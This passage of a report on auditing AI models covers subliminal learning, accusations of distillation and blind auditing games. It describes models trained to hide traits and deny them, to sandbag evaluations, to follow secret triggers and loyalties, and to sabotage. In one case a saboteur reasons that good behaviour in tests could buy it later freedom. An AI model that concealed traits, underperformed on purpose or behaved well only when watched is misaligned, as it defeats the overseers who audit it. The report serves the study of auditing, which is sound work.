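In its main form, the test requires grey-box access, the teacher, the student's starting model and the training settings. The researchers could measure the false positive rate because they had chosen which records to use. A hospital could do the same if it had kept a random half of its records out of the training. The test can't establish that a company secretly used Claude as a teacher, because it requires a known teacher and is only for finding out which records were used.

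### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

All these methods look for traces in the finished model. If investigators could read the training data instead, one might expect them to find the source of any trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that they might not, in experiments on what they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

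1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and the marks between them.
4. Train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases the student named cats much more often than before, although no list mentioned an animal. Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from independently trained ones.

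Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% with no system prompt.

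Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get a preference to transfer with all the weights adjustable, in a small model called Pythia-160M. They also found that the teacher and student don't need to share a base model, though the effect is much weaker if they don't. They counted the training runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any of the control students did, and measured how much the probability of that animal rose in those runs compared with the controls:

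| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Skills can transfer in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model with extra training in counting letters answered ordinary instructions. A copy of the teacher's base model, trained on those answers, got better at counting letters. A student from another model family did not improve (9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for its control).

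A model can therefore pick up a trait from data in which no reader could find it. Even if an auditor reads every document in a training set and finds nothing about cats, the data may still have caused a preference for cats. The auditor would learn more from knowing which model wrote each document and whether that model is related to the one under investigation.

Statistics can sometimes detect the signal. Tang and colleagues created new lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared, and in Pythia these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. An auditor could therefore look for unusual frequencies, but would need to compare them with those in lists the same teacher produced without the preference.

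Model names can spread in a similar way. In *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and removed every answer that named a model or a company. Open models trained on the remaining answers often began to call themselves GPT or Claude. A model could therefore call itself Claude because of its training data, even if a search of those data for "Claude" finds nothing.

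### What did American companies accuse Chinese companies of?

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, the company accused three Chinese competitors of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Targets included |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of software tools |
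| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning, coding, use of software tools |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |

This evidence came from Anthropic's own records, not from the behaviour of the Chinese models. The records included internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its product plans. Anthropic also had the prompts as evidence. In its prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would be useful as training data.

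OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three companies Anthropic named had responded publicly by publication.

Unlike any test of a finished model, account records can show who asked the questions and what answers they received, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. Anthropic inferred from the volume and pattern of the requests that the companies were training on the answers. That is by far the most likely reason for sending millions of repetitive prompts through fraudulent accounts, but outsiders can't inspect the records.

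The models' behaviour only partly fits the accusations. Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude fits Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot. But the classifiers misclassified most of the texts by MiniMax's M3 as GPT's and found little or no trace of Claude in them, although Anthropic had attributed by far the most exchanges to MiniMax. Desai and colleagues cite a later US government advisory that says MiniMax distilled GPT-5, which would explain the resemblance to GPT. MiniMax may still have trained on Claude's output, since a model trained on answers about coding may not pick up Claude's way of writing stories. Claude could have left even fewer traces in DeepSeek's models if DeepSeek used it to grade answers, because a model that learns from grades may never be trained on text that Claude wrote.

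A watermark could connect the account records to a finished model. If Anthropic had watermarked its replies to suspicious accounts, it could later have checked its competitors' models for the watermark.

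## Can outside testers find a trait that a system conceals?

Most of the biases described so far were probably accidents, and nobody had trained the systems to hide them. Models may leave such biases out of their written reasoning, but a tester who compares enough answers can still find them. A developer, or someone who has tampered with the training data, could give a model a trait on purpose. The model might show the trait only to certain users and deny having it when asked.

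Outsiders can't measure how often they miss such traits by testing commercial models, because they don't know which models have one. Researchers therefore run blind tests, often called auditing games, on models they have made themselves:

1. One team trains a model to have a secret trait, and usually also to deny it.
2. The team checks that the model really does show the trait.
3. Other teams, which know nothing about the trait, investigate the model for a limited time. They may have different levels of access.
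4. Each team names the trait it thinks the model has, and a referee compares the answers with the truth.

### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, ran the test that much of the later work builds on. Their model's hidden objective was to please a reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training in place of human raters. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how they built a copy from Llama 3.3, following the same three stages:

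1. They trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these biases, but left out five.
3. They trained it not to reveal the objective under questioning.

The copy also exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, so it had apparently learned a general aim of scoring well, not just a list of habits.

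Four teams investigated the original model, and three found the objective. The fourth, the only team limited to black-box access and without the training data, did not. This suggests that black-box access was not enough, but only one team worked under those conditions. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this team.

Black-box methods revealed some clues. When Marks and colleagues had the original model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. When the model completed a description of an assistant behaving strangely, 11.4% did. On the copy, both methods almost always failed after the third stage of training. An audit's result therefore depends on the concealment training as well as on the auditor's access.

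Anthropic later set the same challenge for AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time and tended to fix on early hypotheses. Pooling many agents' findings raised the rate to 42%. The data search and the tools for examining internal activity were key to success, but they aren't available to a tester with black-box access.

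### Secrets that are easier to extract

In other tests, black-box methods did better than methods that look inside the model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman or, in another version, a man. The auditor, a smaller language model, had to guess the secret.

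The most effective methods had the model continue a reply or a user's message that the tester had begun. They revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but did little to reveal the secret word. Tools that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case its internal activity may contain no sign of it.

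The auditor had a big advantage because the researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. When the secret was a gender, a guess would be right half the time. The design of the models also affected which tools looked best. In an earlier draft, two of the three kinds of model had trained only on conversations related to their secrets, which made the internal tools unrealistically effective. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

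### AuditBench

A larger collection of models, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), allows a fairer comparison of methods. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback. The models learned these traits either from example conversations or from documents describing them. The researchers then trained the models not to confess to their traits, using a weaker and a stronger version of this training. They report that the stronger version cut the confession rate from about 51% to 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% in those trained on conversations.

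The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. These are the average success rates for some of the tools:

| What the investigator could do | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and write system prompts | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Also have the model complete many varied texts | Black-box, with control over raw text | 58.0% |
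| Also have it write many user messages | Black-box, with control over raw text | 53.2% |
| Also have it continue many partly written replies | Black-box, with control over the reply's opening | 51.6% |
| Also adjust its internal activity to encourage honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In the last case, the models often reported faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best white-box tool reached only 44%.

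The three best tools are "black-box" in a loose sense. They need only inputs and outputs, but they rely on writing the opening of a reply or removing the formatting that marks whose turn it is, and a chatbot's website doesn't let its users do either. An ordinary user's options are closest to those in the first row.

The results also varied widely between models. Text completion found the trait more than 80% of the time in models that had learned it from documents, perhaps because it resembles their training. In the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a commercial model with a concealed trait.

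Shenoy and colleagues took a different approach, which requires the model's weights. They trained many copies of a model to have known traits, then trained a small set of added weights that makes any of the copies describe its own trait. When they attached this set to the AuditBench models, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time. They give 53% for the next-best tool, but the 58.0% in the table would reduce their lead to one point. On the copy of Marks and colleagues' model, the added weights revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective behind them. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) also used blends of the copies to train such weights, which raised the rate of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 points.

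### False accusations

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden trait, so the benchmark's success rates don't show how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in a blind test at the UK's AI Security Institute. Two of the five models were sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The other three had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

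The testers spent 160 person-hours on black-box tests and measurements of internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missing one of the two real sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

Black-box tests failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked ordinary. Training a model on one correct answer to a question from the test worked best. This restored the full ability of every sandbagger, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

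### Why rare triggers are hard to find

In most of these tests the trait was fairly common once the tester raised the right subject. A trait that seldom appears is much harder to find. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance that at least one of n prompts brings out a behaviour:

chance = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first prompt brings it out, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. Suppose the behaviour appears in 1 of 10,000 ordinary prompts and a tester picks prompts at random. The formula becomes:

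chance = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If a system shows a behaviour in one of every 10,000 responses, a tester who sends 1,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 30,000 prompts, or roughly 3 divided by the rate. If 1,000 random prompts produce no sign of the behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 0.3%. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still show it about 3,000 times a day.

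Testers can learn more from a small sample by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce the behaviour, even if it doesn't on the first try. Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the true value. Estimating such small probabilities requires grey-box access or very many repeated queries.

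The forecast also assumes that ordinary prompts give some hint of the behaviour, but they may give none if a secret password triggers it. An eight-letter password has about 209 billion possibilities, and a guess with seven letters right may have no effect.

A trigger can also be a situation. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them in about 70% of conversations. The rate was at most 2.5% when those views were absent and 1% when they favoured someone else.

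Five black-box methods found nothing when the testers didn't know the politician's name, even if they knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. Once they had the name, the best method worked in 17% of attempts. Each method's score of zero on a model is based on only 30 attempts, so the true success rate could be as high as about 10%. It is probably much lower, because all five methods scored zero on every model.

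An auditor who had the training data would have done better. A language model read random samples of the data and rated how worrying each conversation was. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though less precisely than when they were more common. A trait that spreads through subliminal learning would escape this check because the individual examples look harmless.

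### Choosing better questions

A tester who knows roughly where to look needs far fewer prompts. If well-chosen prompts raise the chance of seeing a behaviour from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, about 150 of them are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Automated questioners try to choose such prompts. The questioner is a language model that starts from a short instruction, invents a scenario and uses each reply to choose its next question. Anthropic ran one such tool, *Petri*, on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions and found examples of the models deceiving and cooperating with misuse.

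A questioner can narrow the search for a hidden trait by having the model write user messages. One AuditBench model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The investigator rarely found this trait through chat, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the model had to write user messages, in many of them the user claimed to work there. The investigator then ran a paired test, comparing how the model treated users from different companies. It found the trait in 29 of 32 runs on the versions with weaker concealment training.

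Automated questioners can also miss what their instructions don't cover. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern sabotage and similar dangers. When Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave their investigator Petri's results, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It found excessive deference to users more often, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare less often, in 37 runs instead of 60, because it followed Petri's leads and asked fewer questions of its own.

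People are still useful for reading the results of automated tests. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran about 2,100 automated conversations with each. The automated summaries and scores identified only one saboteur. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. Guessing would do this one time in 32. The conversations contained evidence against the other two saboteurs that the averages had obscured.

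### What if the model recognises the test?

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that capable models can recognise tests and suppress misbehaviour in them, so finding no failures is no longer strong evidence that a model is safe. One of the saboteurs came close to doing this. It wrote in its reasoning that a scenario might be a test, and that good behaviour could earn it more freedom for sabotage later.

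Suppose an audit has a 95% chance of exposing a trait if the model doesn't recognise the audit. A model with the trait then passes 5% of the time, and one without it always passes, so a pass is 20 times as likely from a model without the trait. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that the model recognises the audit and behaves well throughout. A model with the trait then passes 81% of the time, and the ratio falls from 20 to about 1.2. Asking more questions of the same kind would barely help, but questions copied from real use might, because they are harder to recognise as a test.

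If a model shows the trait during a test, it has the trait at least under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test.

### How much access does a serious audit need?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. Testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and are likely to miss a behaviour that depends on an unusual trigger. A company that knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the fault. White-box access lets auditors search more efficiently for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and check for hidden abilities by training the model further. With documents and data, they can trace a fault to its cause. *AI Integrity* (2026) goes further and states that black-box tests are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, behaviours that a secret trigger sets off.

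One argument for black-box testing is that the public has no other option. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum that an informative audit requires, and points out that its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. A journalist who tests a chatbot through its website tests the model, system prompt and filters together, as customers use them. An auditor who examines only the weights could miss a bias that comes from the prompt. But black-box results cover only the inputs that the tester tried, so they can miss a trait that appears only in response to a rare trigger.

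The AuditBench results and those of Cywiński and colleagues also favour black-box tools, but they don't show that auditors should do without the weights. An auditor who has the weights can also run every black-box test, with more control than a company's website allows. The white-box tools may also improve, since AuditBench's investigator often failed to use the evidence they produced. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose traits emerged gradually. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) addresses this by testing Chinese models that their developers censored, instead of models with planted secrets.

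Black-box testing is often enough to find traits that show up in ordinary conversation. For traits that appear only under narrow triggers, Casper and colleagues make the stronger case that testers need more access. Access to the training data may be the most useful kind, since searching the data helped expose the hidden objective and the planted loyalty. In the sandbagging test, measurements of internal activity did better than black-box tests and correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms.

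Outside auditors still depend mostly on the access developers agree to give them, which is often only black-box. Laws can require an audit without specifying what the auditor may see, and Casper and colleagues found that many audit proposals did not specify this. The EU's AI Act is more specific. Since August 2026, Article 92 has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, and to request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Only the Commission has this power, so a university or newspaper that suspects a hidden trait still has to rely on the access the company offers its customers.
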